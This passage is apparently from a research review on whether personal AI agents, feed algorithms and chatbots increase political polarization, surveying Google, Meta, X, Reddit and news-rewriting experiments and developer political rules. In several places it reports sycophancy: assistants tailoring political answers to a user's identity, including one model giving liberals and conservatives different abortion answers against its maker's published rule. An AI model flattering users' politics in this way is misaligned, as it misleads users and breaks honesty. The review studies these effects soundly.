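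A company could test this by turning off memory for six months for a random group of willing users. It could then compare their opinions, certainty and ratings of both parties with those of users who kept memory on. Outside researchers would have to build their own assistant and persuade people to use it, as Velez and colleagues did.

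## What research on filter bubbles found

Nobody has followed people for months while an assistant agreed with them, but researchers have spent more than a decade testing a similar worry about search engines and social feeds. The activist Eli Pariser named it in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser argued that Google and Facebook were learning what each person liked and leaving out the rest, so people were increasingly seeing different information without knowing it. In one of Pariser's examples, two friends searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and one got news about the spill while the other got investment information.

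The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a related worry ten years earlier, in *Republic.com*, about people who filter the news for themselves. He feared they would assemble a "Daily Me", a personal newspaper that never surprised them, and would talk mostly to people who agreed with them, which tends to make groups more extreme. Researchers often call the result of such choices an echo chamber, to distinguish it from a filter bubble. A personal agent could produce both, since it follows its user's instructions and also guesses the user's interests.

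Arguments about filter bubbles often fail to distinguish between what an algorithm shows people, what people choose to read, and how this affects their opinions. Someone may have a one-sided feed but scroll past the politics in it, or read only partisan articles and keep the same opinions.

### What Google showed people and what they chose

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, measured what people saw separately from what they chose. Around the 2018 and 2020 American elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their browsing history and the Google results they saw. It captured 105,327 results pages from 276 people for 2018 and 227,659 from 459 people for 2020.

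The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table gives the gap between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Among the results they clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Among all the sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

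For scale, the Washington Post and the New York Times were 0.026 apart, and Fox News and Breitbart were 0.134 apart. Google therefore showed strong partisans on both sides nearly the same mix of outlets, while the gap in what they read was more than three times as wide. The small difference in results came largely from the search terms people used and from characteristics such as age.

Similarly, strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats did, though Google did not show them more of it. About 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all engagement with unreliable news, so a low average can hide a small group that engages with a lot of it.

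The study scored whole outlets, so it would miss differences between people who saw different articles from the same newspaper. Its participants were also volunteers willing to have their browsing recorded. But the result agrees with earlier work. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, said that in findings going back to 2013, they had never found Google strongly personalising results by party (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*).

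### How much like-minded content Facebook users saw

On Facebook, people mostly see posts from friends, pages and groups they have chosen. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's data on American adults to measure how many of those sources shared the user's politics. Facebook's software estimated each person's political leaning, and the leaning of a page or group was the average of its audience's.

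The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But only about 7% of what the median user saw was political, and about 7% was news. A liberal friend's holiday photos count as like-minded content for a liberal, so the like-minded shares overstate how much political agreement people saw.

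Experiments from the same project show how much of this came from Facebook's ranking. Meta and a group of outside academics changed the feeds of randomly selected volunteers for three months around the 2020 presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same team removed all reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feed. The table combines figures from these studies with those in Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

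| Feed | From like-minded sources | From opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's normal ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Without Facebook's ranking algorithm, nearly half of what people saw still came from like-minded sources. On this measure, ranking accounted for 5.6 percentage points, or about a tenth of the like-minded content, and people's own networks accounted for most of the rest. That may understate the algorithm's effect, because people could have followed some of the accounts in their networks after Facebook showed them.

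People's choices also mattered once the posts appeared. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, participants became more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts that remained and less likely to respond to any given post from the other side.

There is still a dispute about political news. Another study in the project covered 208 million users and 35,000 websites. Iyer reports that liberal and conservative audiences grew further apart at each stage, from the posts people could have seen, to those in their feeds, to those they clicked or shared. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* objects that the effect of ranking appears only when the researchers count by website. A YouTube video that only conservatives watch then looks politically mixed, because liberals use YouTube too. When they count by individual link, ranking makes no difference to the separation.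 The objection seems sound, since people read articles and watch videos, not whole websites.

### What the Meta experiments did to opinions

None of the three changes to people's feeds had a measurable effect on polarization. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which had 23,377 participants, those with the altered feed saw 92 posts from like-minded sources on a typical day, compared with 143 in the control group. After the election, the two groups did not differ measurably on any of eight main outcomes, which included affective polarization, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also found no effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little knowledge of politics.

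The chronological feed changed people's experience of Facebook even more. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), uncivil posts fell by 43% and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%. People also spent much less time on the site. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective or ideological polarization. Removing reshares cut the political news participants saw by more than half and reduced their knowledge of the news, but it did not reduce polarization.

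These results support the small-effects view. They also weaken Brady and Finkel's argument that assistants will have the same effects as feeds. If angry posts in a ranked feed were making people dislike the other party, that dislike should have eased somewhat after three months with far fewer of them.

But three months is a short time compared with the years people had spent on Facebook, and participants still had television, friends and other websites. Their friends also had ranked feeds, which affected what those friends posted and shared. Nyhan and colleagues add that showing people less like-minded content may reduce polarization by less than showing them more would increase it. For ethical reasons, they did not test an increase.

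Meta's involvement is another concern, although the company could not block publication and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

A more specific dispute concerns the timing of the chronological-feed experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate set of Facebook data, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so for more than half of that time Guess and colleagues were probably comparing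 the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm.

This is a strong objection to the finding that ranking protected people from untrustworthy content, but a weaker one to the results on polarization, since Bagchi and colleagues did not measure opinions. The chronological feed might have reduced polarization compared with Facebook's everyday algorithm, but nobody tested that. The objection applies less to the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both groups.

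### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments tested what happens when people stop using a feed algorithm they are used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either its ranked feed or a chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment turned the algorithm on for some of them and off for some of the others.

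Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Turning it off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Affective polarization and attachment to a party did not change in either case.

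Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts.

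The same process could explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm had no effect, since it had already been influencing people's choices for about ten years. But the estimated effect of turning on X's algorithm is based on about 1,200 people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed, and they may react differently from other users.

X's algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats as well, raising it from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts in their feeds. That looks more like a push in one direction than the separate bubble for each side that Pariser feared, so it supports the control view. Elon Musk may not have intended this, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

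Most of the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. If that is right, the algorithm may have moved the parties slightly further apart on issues without making them dislike each other more. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) that a more targeted treatment can change affective polarization quickly.

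### How rewarding engagement can make reading more extreme

For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site to watch a ranking develop from the start. In the main experiment, first reported in October 2025, 1,534 Americans saw lists of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each participant picked one article to read and said whether they would like or share it. Each choice could move the article up the list for later participants.

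Some participants shared a single list that ranked articles by clicks alone. Others had a list shaped only by people on their own political side, in which a like or share counted as 100 extra clicks. Centrist articles rose towards the top of the shared list, with an average position of 2.4. On the right-leaning participants' list, centrist articles averaged 5.5 and far-right ones 3.2.

People on the left and the right who had the personalised lists clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, because people with extreme views reacted more readily to what they read. Participants with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, while the others did so for 30% to 40%. When likes strongly affect the ranking, people with extreme views largely determine which articles moderates on their side see first, and people click more on articles near the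 top.

The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, both affected how much the two sides' reading differed, but personalisation had the larger effect. Participants also had to choose a news article, whereas most people on Facebook can scroll for some time without seeing one.

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks rather than opinions, so their result is compatible with those of Meta's Facebook experiments, which also changed what people saw and clicked on. Together, the studies suggest that a ranking can change what people read within weeks while their dislike of the other party stays about the same. It is still unknown whether years of reading more extreme material would change that dislike.

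### What carries over to assistants

Politics was a small part of what people saw on Facebook, and it is a small part of what they ask assistants about. This is one reason to expect assistants to have small effects too, at least until daily briefings make political news a regular part of using them.

The reassuring result about Google is harder to apply to assistants. Google showed Democrats and Republicans similar results, and they then chose different links. An assistant gives one answer instead of a list, so Democrats and Republicans who received the same answer would have less opportunity to choose different sources. That would support the convergence view. But assistants have more information about their users than Google's results seemed to reflect, and several tests have found that they adjust political answers to a user's identity. Users would also find it harder to avoid a slanted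 answer than to skip a partisan link, because they can't choose sources that the assistant left out. Users still choose their questions, and these tend to be more one-sided than their web searches.

Assistants also lack Facebook's main source of like-minded content, the people and pages each user followed. An assistant that searches the web doesn't rank its answers by other users' likes either, so the loop that D'Ignazi and colleagues found should be weaker. The loop could return if a personal agent summarises social media, because the agent would take in whatever the feed has already promoted. It could also return if a company trains its model on users' ratings, because people with strong views may rate more answers and so have more influence over everyone's assistant.

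Gauthier and colleagues' explanation has a close parallel in assistants' memory. After a month of clicks on stories about border crime, an agent may save the subject as an interest, and the user may keep getting such stories long after the reason for those clicks has passed. Turning memory off for long-standing users might therefore change nothing, even if memory had influenced them at first. A better experiment would also turn memory on for a random half of new users, before the assistant had learned anything about them.

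## What happens to polarization when software chooses or rewrites the news

No long trial has measured polarization among people whose own agent chooses their news. Nobody has adequately tested over a long period whether even ordinary chatbot use moderates people's views or mirrors them, according to *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed people's social media feeds, reworded their news or had them talk politics with a chatbot. In most of these, researchers rather than users decided what to change.

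### Six months of altered feeds

The largest experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning an American presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 9,386 people who had installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five ranking programs, which used language models to judge posts.

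| Ranking program | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not distinguishable from zero |
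| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Across all five programs, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which shrank the gap between their ratings of the two by about 1.5 points out of 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop equals roughly two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it is, since a 1.5-point change in one person's feelings would be hard to notice.

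Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one could have been statistically significant by chance. All five estimates for polarization were in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although all five relied on the same control group. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but those with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the others.

The result is consistent with the Meta experiments, since Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects more than four times as large. Both results fit the small-effects view.

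On average, the altered feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The increase on X weakens Brady and Finkel's argument about commercial pressure, because if a less divisive feed can hold people's attention slightly better than the existing one, a company that wants attention does not have to divide its users. But people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those who had Add News or Challenging Stereotypes.

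People disliked each other slightly less, but none of the programs measurably improved their knowledge of the news, not even the one that added news. This differs from the convergence view, in which people come together because they are better informed.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their normal feeds on their phones. Their friends' feeds did not change either. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because politicians and journalists would have less reason to post outrage. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

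### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and the researchers classed posts with at least four as hostile. For a week, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more to others'. The 1,256 participants rated the opposing party before and after the week.

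People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points more warmly than a control group did, and people who saw more of them rated it 2.5 points more coldly. Both estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.1 points. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day but added only 11, so a few extra hostile posts may do about as much harm as removing most of them does good.

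Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. Liking and reposting did not change measurably. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the changes in feeling lasted.

Piccardi and colleagues, unlike the Meta researchers, changed feeds based on the content of the posts, which may be why they found an effect within a week. A personal agent could also change feeds this way.

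### What people click on and what they say they want

Economists call preferences inferred from people's behaviour "revealed preferences" and the ones people report "stated preferences". Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, while agents that follow instructions would rely more on stated ones.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten posts the algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated each post and said whether they wanted to see others like it.

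The posts the algorithm chose were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the newest posts and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Overall, people wanted the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the newest posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the political posts it chose less than the political posts among the newest ones (by 0.18 standard deviations).

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by what that person had said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before, so these readers apparently wanted less hostility towards their own side rather than less hostility in general.

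This is a problem for the idea that agents will reduce polarization just by doing what users ask. But the test used only about twenty posts per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so it may have included few polite posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts that did not attack their author's opponents, hostility fell without the feed becoming more one-sided. Adding a small rule like this to the user's wishes might therefore avoid much of the problem.

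*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts X's algorithm promoted tended to express values they cared less about (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats. Replies may explain part of this gap between what people want and what they get.

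Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but also replied to posts they objected to. According to code Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues had usable data on these interactions from only 149 people, and they say this explanation still needs a causal test. A news agent could also show people more of what they object to if it treated an angry follow-up question as a sign of interest.

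### Six stories ranked in three ways

Bridging-based ranking gives the highest rank to posts that people on both political sides receive well. A simple version scores each post by its approval among the side that likes it less, so enthusiasm from one side cannot make up for dislike from the other.

Suppose an agent is choosing three stories for a conservative user who supports an immigration bill. All the numbers below are invented.

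| Story | Chance of a click | User's stated interest (0 to 10) | Approval on the left | Approval on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator calls the bill's opponents traitors | 30% | 2 | 5% | 45% |
| Police and protesters clash over the bill | 25% | 3 | 35% | 40% |
| Opinion column: the country needs this bill | 18% | 8 | 20% | 80% |
| What the bill would change, clause by clause | 9% | 9 | 70% | 65% |
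| Farmers fear the bill will leave crops unpicked | 8% | 4 | 75% | 50% |
| Both parties vote to reopen a rural hospital | 6% | 7 | 80% | 78% |

Each way of ranking gives a different top three.

| Place | By predicted clicks | By the user's stated wishes | By approval on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traitors | Clause by clause | Hospital |
| 2 | Clash | Opinion column | Clause by clause |
| 3 | Opinion column | Hospital | Farmers |

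Ranking by clicks gives the user an insult, a street fight and a column they already agree with. Ranking by the user's stated wishes removes the insult and the fight but keeps the column, which is similar to what Milli and colleagues found. Only bridging includes the story about the farmers' objection to the bill. A user who asked for the best argument on each side would probably get that story without bridging, so the result depends heavily on what people ask for.

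Bridging also has drawbacks. In this example, it ranks the hospital story above the one about the bill, though the bill may be the more important news. It could also hide a well-documented story about corruption in one party if that party's supporters disliked it.

The Diverse Approval program in Stray and colleagues' experiment came closest to this kind of ranking. Its effect on polarization was not distinguishable from zero, and it was the only one of the five programs that reduced the time people spent on X. So far, the evidence is slightly better for ranking hostile posts lower or adding news than for bridging alone, though the differences between the programs may be due to chance.

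### Rewording partisan news

An agent can also change how stories are written without changing which ones it selects. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this with opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC. In the first experiment, a language model replaced emotive words with milder ones. The 179 Republicans who took part trusted the milder headlines no more than the originals, and were no more willing to consider the views in them.

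In the second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives found the new versions more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against them.

If browsers' summaries only soften the words, the milder tone that Xia and colleagues found in them may therefore change readers' reactions very little. But Feroz and Kunst measured trust in headlines, and people can trust a headline more without disliking the other party any less. Also, if a model reframes a column until its opponents think it is fair, the column may no longer make the argument its author intended.

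*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of user control over rewriting. The researchers built a news app that used GPT-4o to rewrite Associated Press stories. Some users could set sliders to make every story more positive, more negative, simpler or more entertaining. They could also choose a liberal version, a conservative version or one with the opinions removed. For example, a conservative version might say that inflation was still above target, while a liberal one might say it was well below its peak. Other users got one fixed version and didn't know that other versions existed.

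The researchers paid people to use the app for ten days and let them continue unpaid for another ten. Customization made people more satisfied with the news but had no effect on polarization or factual knowledge, and the estimates were precise.

This supports the small-effects view, at least for wording. But everyone saw the same stories, and during the paid period they used the app for only about four minutes a day. The slant was also mild. When other people compared a political version with the regular one, they identified the slant about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that chose different stories for liberals and conservatives might have a larger effect.

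### Why simulated readers are weak evidence

Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on six language models playing people with the same profiles as the real participants. The simulated conservatives responded clearly to the milder words that had no effect on real ones. In the second experiment, they mostly moved in the same direction as real conservatives but sometimes much further. Three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly, and all six wrongly predicted that the new framing would work best on people with strong party loyalties.

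These errors are another reason to be cautious about Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations. Some simulations have further weaknesses. In one experiment in *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (2026), two of three moderate Republican agents became slightly more hostile to Democrats after an extremist Democratic agent posted to them. The researchers ran that simulation only once, so a second run might have come out differently.

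Offline tests of personal agents have a similar problem. Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *InstructAgent*, designed an agent to shield users from a platform's recommendations, and reported that it reduced echo-chamber effects. They tested it without live users or news, using old records of people's choices of books, films and local businesses, and instructions that a language model had written from reviews.

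### Talking with a chatbot from the other party

Conversations have produced the largest effects on feelings about the other party, but most of these effects fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with a chatbot that answered as a typical supporter of the opposing party. In one experiment, Democrats who spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a "Republican" chatbot then rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders.

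The chatbots did not accurately represent real voters. The Republican chatbot expressed less concern for green products than real Republicans do. But Democrats had thought Republicans cared even less, so the conversation still moved their beliefs closer to the truth.

In a similar experiment with 1,104 Democrats, the gain in warmth was large immediately afterwards (0.46 standard deviations) but only 0.05 a week later, too small to distinguish from zero. A more lasting benefit may be greater willingness to talk to the other party's supporters. After five minutes with a chatbot from the other party, 67% of people chose a real conversation with one of that party's supporters over three minutes thinking about their own death, compared with 61% in the control group.

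In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party and its opinion independently. Each of the 1,983 participants picked an issue and discussed it with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table shows affective polarization on a 100-point scale, relative to participants whose chatbot claimed to belong to their party and agreed with them.

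| Chatbot's party | Agreed with the user | Disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| User's own party | Baseline | −3.1 |
| Other party | −5.3 | −3.0 |

A chatbot that was a political opponent but agreed with people made them warmer towards the other party. One that was an ally but disagreed mostly made them cooler towards their own party, which also counts as lower polarization but is a less attractive way to reduce it. The −3.0 effect of an opponent that disagreed disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

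The baseline, which resembles a flattering assistant, did worst at reducing polarization. This fits the flattery view, but the comparison cannot show that agreement increases polarization, only that the other conversations reduced it more. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so a company that trained its assistant on users' ratings might teach it to avoid such conversations. At least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarization had disappeared.

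Chatbots can also reduce polarization by arguing with people. *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots opposed participants' most polarized views. Participants' opinions became less extreme, and their dislike of the other side fell more when the chatbot listened actively and acknowledged what they said.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue with a chatbot, either for or against their own view, in a competitive debate or a cooperative discussion. People who argued for their own side became less polarized immediately afterwards, probably because the chatbot supplied the opposing arguments. Classroom research, by contrast, suggests that arguing for the other side works better.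 Discussion worked better than debate only among people who argued against their own view.

On average, though, the chatbots did not reduce polarization more than writing an essay alone did. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for the chatbots. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot did about as well overall as paid humans or a fixed text, although the chatbot improved some measures of affective polarization that the other two did not.

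The effects of Walter's chatbots lasted a month, unlike most of the effects described above. The chatbots tried to moderate people's opinions on an issue, and changes of opinion may last longer than changes of feeling. Part of the effect in the earlier persuasion experiments also lasted a month. An assistant that people use every day could renew the warmer feelings, but the eight-week basic income trial found no sign that the effects of repeated arguments accumulate.

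### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Experiments cannot show what happens when millions of people start using an assistant at once. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

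Afterwards, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The average shift would move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Ideological polarization therefore seems to have risen, although comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

The researchers attribute the first change to sycophancy. Comments that showed signs of AI help were more likely to repeat the position of the post they answered. This made comments more partisan when the post came from the writer's own side and more moderate when it came from the other side, but the partisan effect was stronger. The growth in ideological polarization was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI help.

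If this explanation is right, the finding is some of the best non-experimental evidence for the flattery view, though only for opinions. But Wang and colleagues only inferred who used ChatGPT, from signs such as longer comments and more predictable wording. They also measured political slant by counting phrases that members of Congress use, and text written with AI may contain more of those phrases because it is more formal. A comment could then look more partisan even if its author's opinion had not changed.

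ChatGPT also appeared three weeks after the midterm elections, which could have caused the changes instead. The researchers ran several checks for the election and for wider trends on Reddit, and concluded that neither was a likely cause. The milder tone is harder to explain, because it also appeared in comments with no sign of AI help. People may have copied the politer style, or something else on the forum may have changed.

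### What people choose when they have control

Much of the hope for user-controlled agents depends on people wanting something better than what platforms give them. For news, the best evidence on this comes from Chopra and colleagues. People who could choose a political slant spent 37% of their time on the regular version, more than on any other. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% on the conservative one. The more negative version of the news took up only 2% of participants' time.

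When the app offered a "Facts Only" version instead of the political ones, people spent 46% of their time on it and 18% on the regular version. They had to choose "Facts Only" deliberately, so demand for less opinionated news seems to be real, even though some people may have used the regular version only because it was the default. This favours the convergence view over the fear that most people will ask for propaganda, though a quarter of people's time spent on slanted versions is enough to matter if the same users choose them every day.

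Most people may never use such an app. When the researchers offered it to 5,005 people without paying them to download it, 9.6% downloaded it when it included customization and 6.8% when it did not. Those who downloaded it spent about two minutes in it on the first day, and use dropped quickly after that.

On the social network Bluesky, anyone can build a feed and share it. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of these custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them and two who build the tools. Some feeds cover politics, but many serve hobbies, fan communities or professions. Most work by matching keywords. A feed built on the word "immigration" would collect calm and furious posts alike, so users can choose the subject but have little control over the tone.

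Unpaid hobbyists run these feeds, and some pay for their own servers. Bluesky gives them little data on how people use their feeds, so they can't easily tell what to improve. A personal agent would remove some of the work of running feeds, because it could build a feed for one person from a description in ordinary language.

People find it hard to write such a description, though. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports a test in which 400 people described the Bluesky feed they wanted. Some then answered questions from an AI interviewer about cases they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. Of these, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, while 29% preferred the one based on their own description. Someone who asks for "important news" has not said whether that includes good arguments from the other party, and may never think about it unless the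 agent asks.

The agent's questions and options can therefore influence what people read. In Chopra and colleagues' app, both groups had the same stories and the same default, but one group's menu offered partisan versions and the other's offered "Facts Only". The researchers wrote those menus, but in a commercial product the company would write them.

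## Who sets an assistant's political behaviour

A news settings menu is one of the few places where users can directly influence how an assistant handles politics. The table lists the main points of control, from a model's training text to the settings a user can change.

| Point of control | Who holds it | How fast a change can reach users | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, and publishers who allow or block copying | Months, with a new model | Almost nothing |
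| Post-training | The developer | Weeks or months, with a new version | Changes in the answers, but not their cause |
| Written rules for the model | The developer | When training or a system prompt next applies them | The text, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | The operator | The same day | The text, if the operator publishes it |
| Sources for searches | The developer, search engines and publishers | The same day | The pages the assistant cites |
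| User settings | The user | At once | Nothing about other people's settings |

Developers have the most power over training, but they don't fully control the results, so a slanted answer doesn't prove that anyone intended it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models sometimes break its published rules. Training may not yet reflect a new rule, or may accidentally teach the opposite. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

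### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The political rules described here come from the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The company has since revised it, for example in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

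OpenAI wants its models, by default, to follow the best evidence on factual questions. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should describe the laws and the main views without taking a side, though they should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On disputed topics, they should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and give each view space according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

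Those two standards can conflict, as in the example of whether tax cuts pay for themselves. OpenAI's rule on factual questions would favour the economists there, but many political questions mix facts with values, and the company does not say which standard takes priority for those.

OpenAI also forbids its models to help anyone manipulate the political views of a particular person or group. A model may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter designed to win over 32-year-old Black men on abortion. Even users who ask a model to change their own minds should get only general arguments, because otherwise people could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. But in the persuasion experiments, tailoring added less than a point to the effect, while general arguments full of facts produced most of it. The rule therefore allows the more persuasive method, although OpenAI's separate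 usage policies prohibit political campaigning and the mass production of political messages.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can change many of the models' defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues against the policy. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A partisan website could offer its readers an assistant like this. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT itself to intentionally compromise objectivity.

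OpenAI has also made a commitment against flattery. In its own products, only an explicit instruction should make answers less objective, not personalisation. A ChatGPT user who has complained about immigration for months should get the same balanced answer as anyone else, unless they ask for something different. But in Timoneda's test, GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion when they had only stated their opinions and asked for a direct answer. Because OpenAI has published its rule, outsiders can at least call this a failure to follow it.

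Anthropic similarly wants Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to be able to put each side's case in a way that side would recognise. But it has also trained Claude on a statement that Claude does not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. Writing a persuasive essay on request could fit the aim of putting each side's case but conflict with this statement, depending largely on what counts as "unduly". Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets businesses that use its models set their own political approach, within its usage policy.

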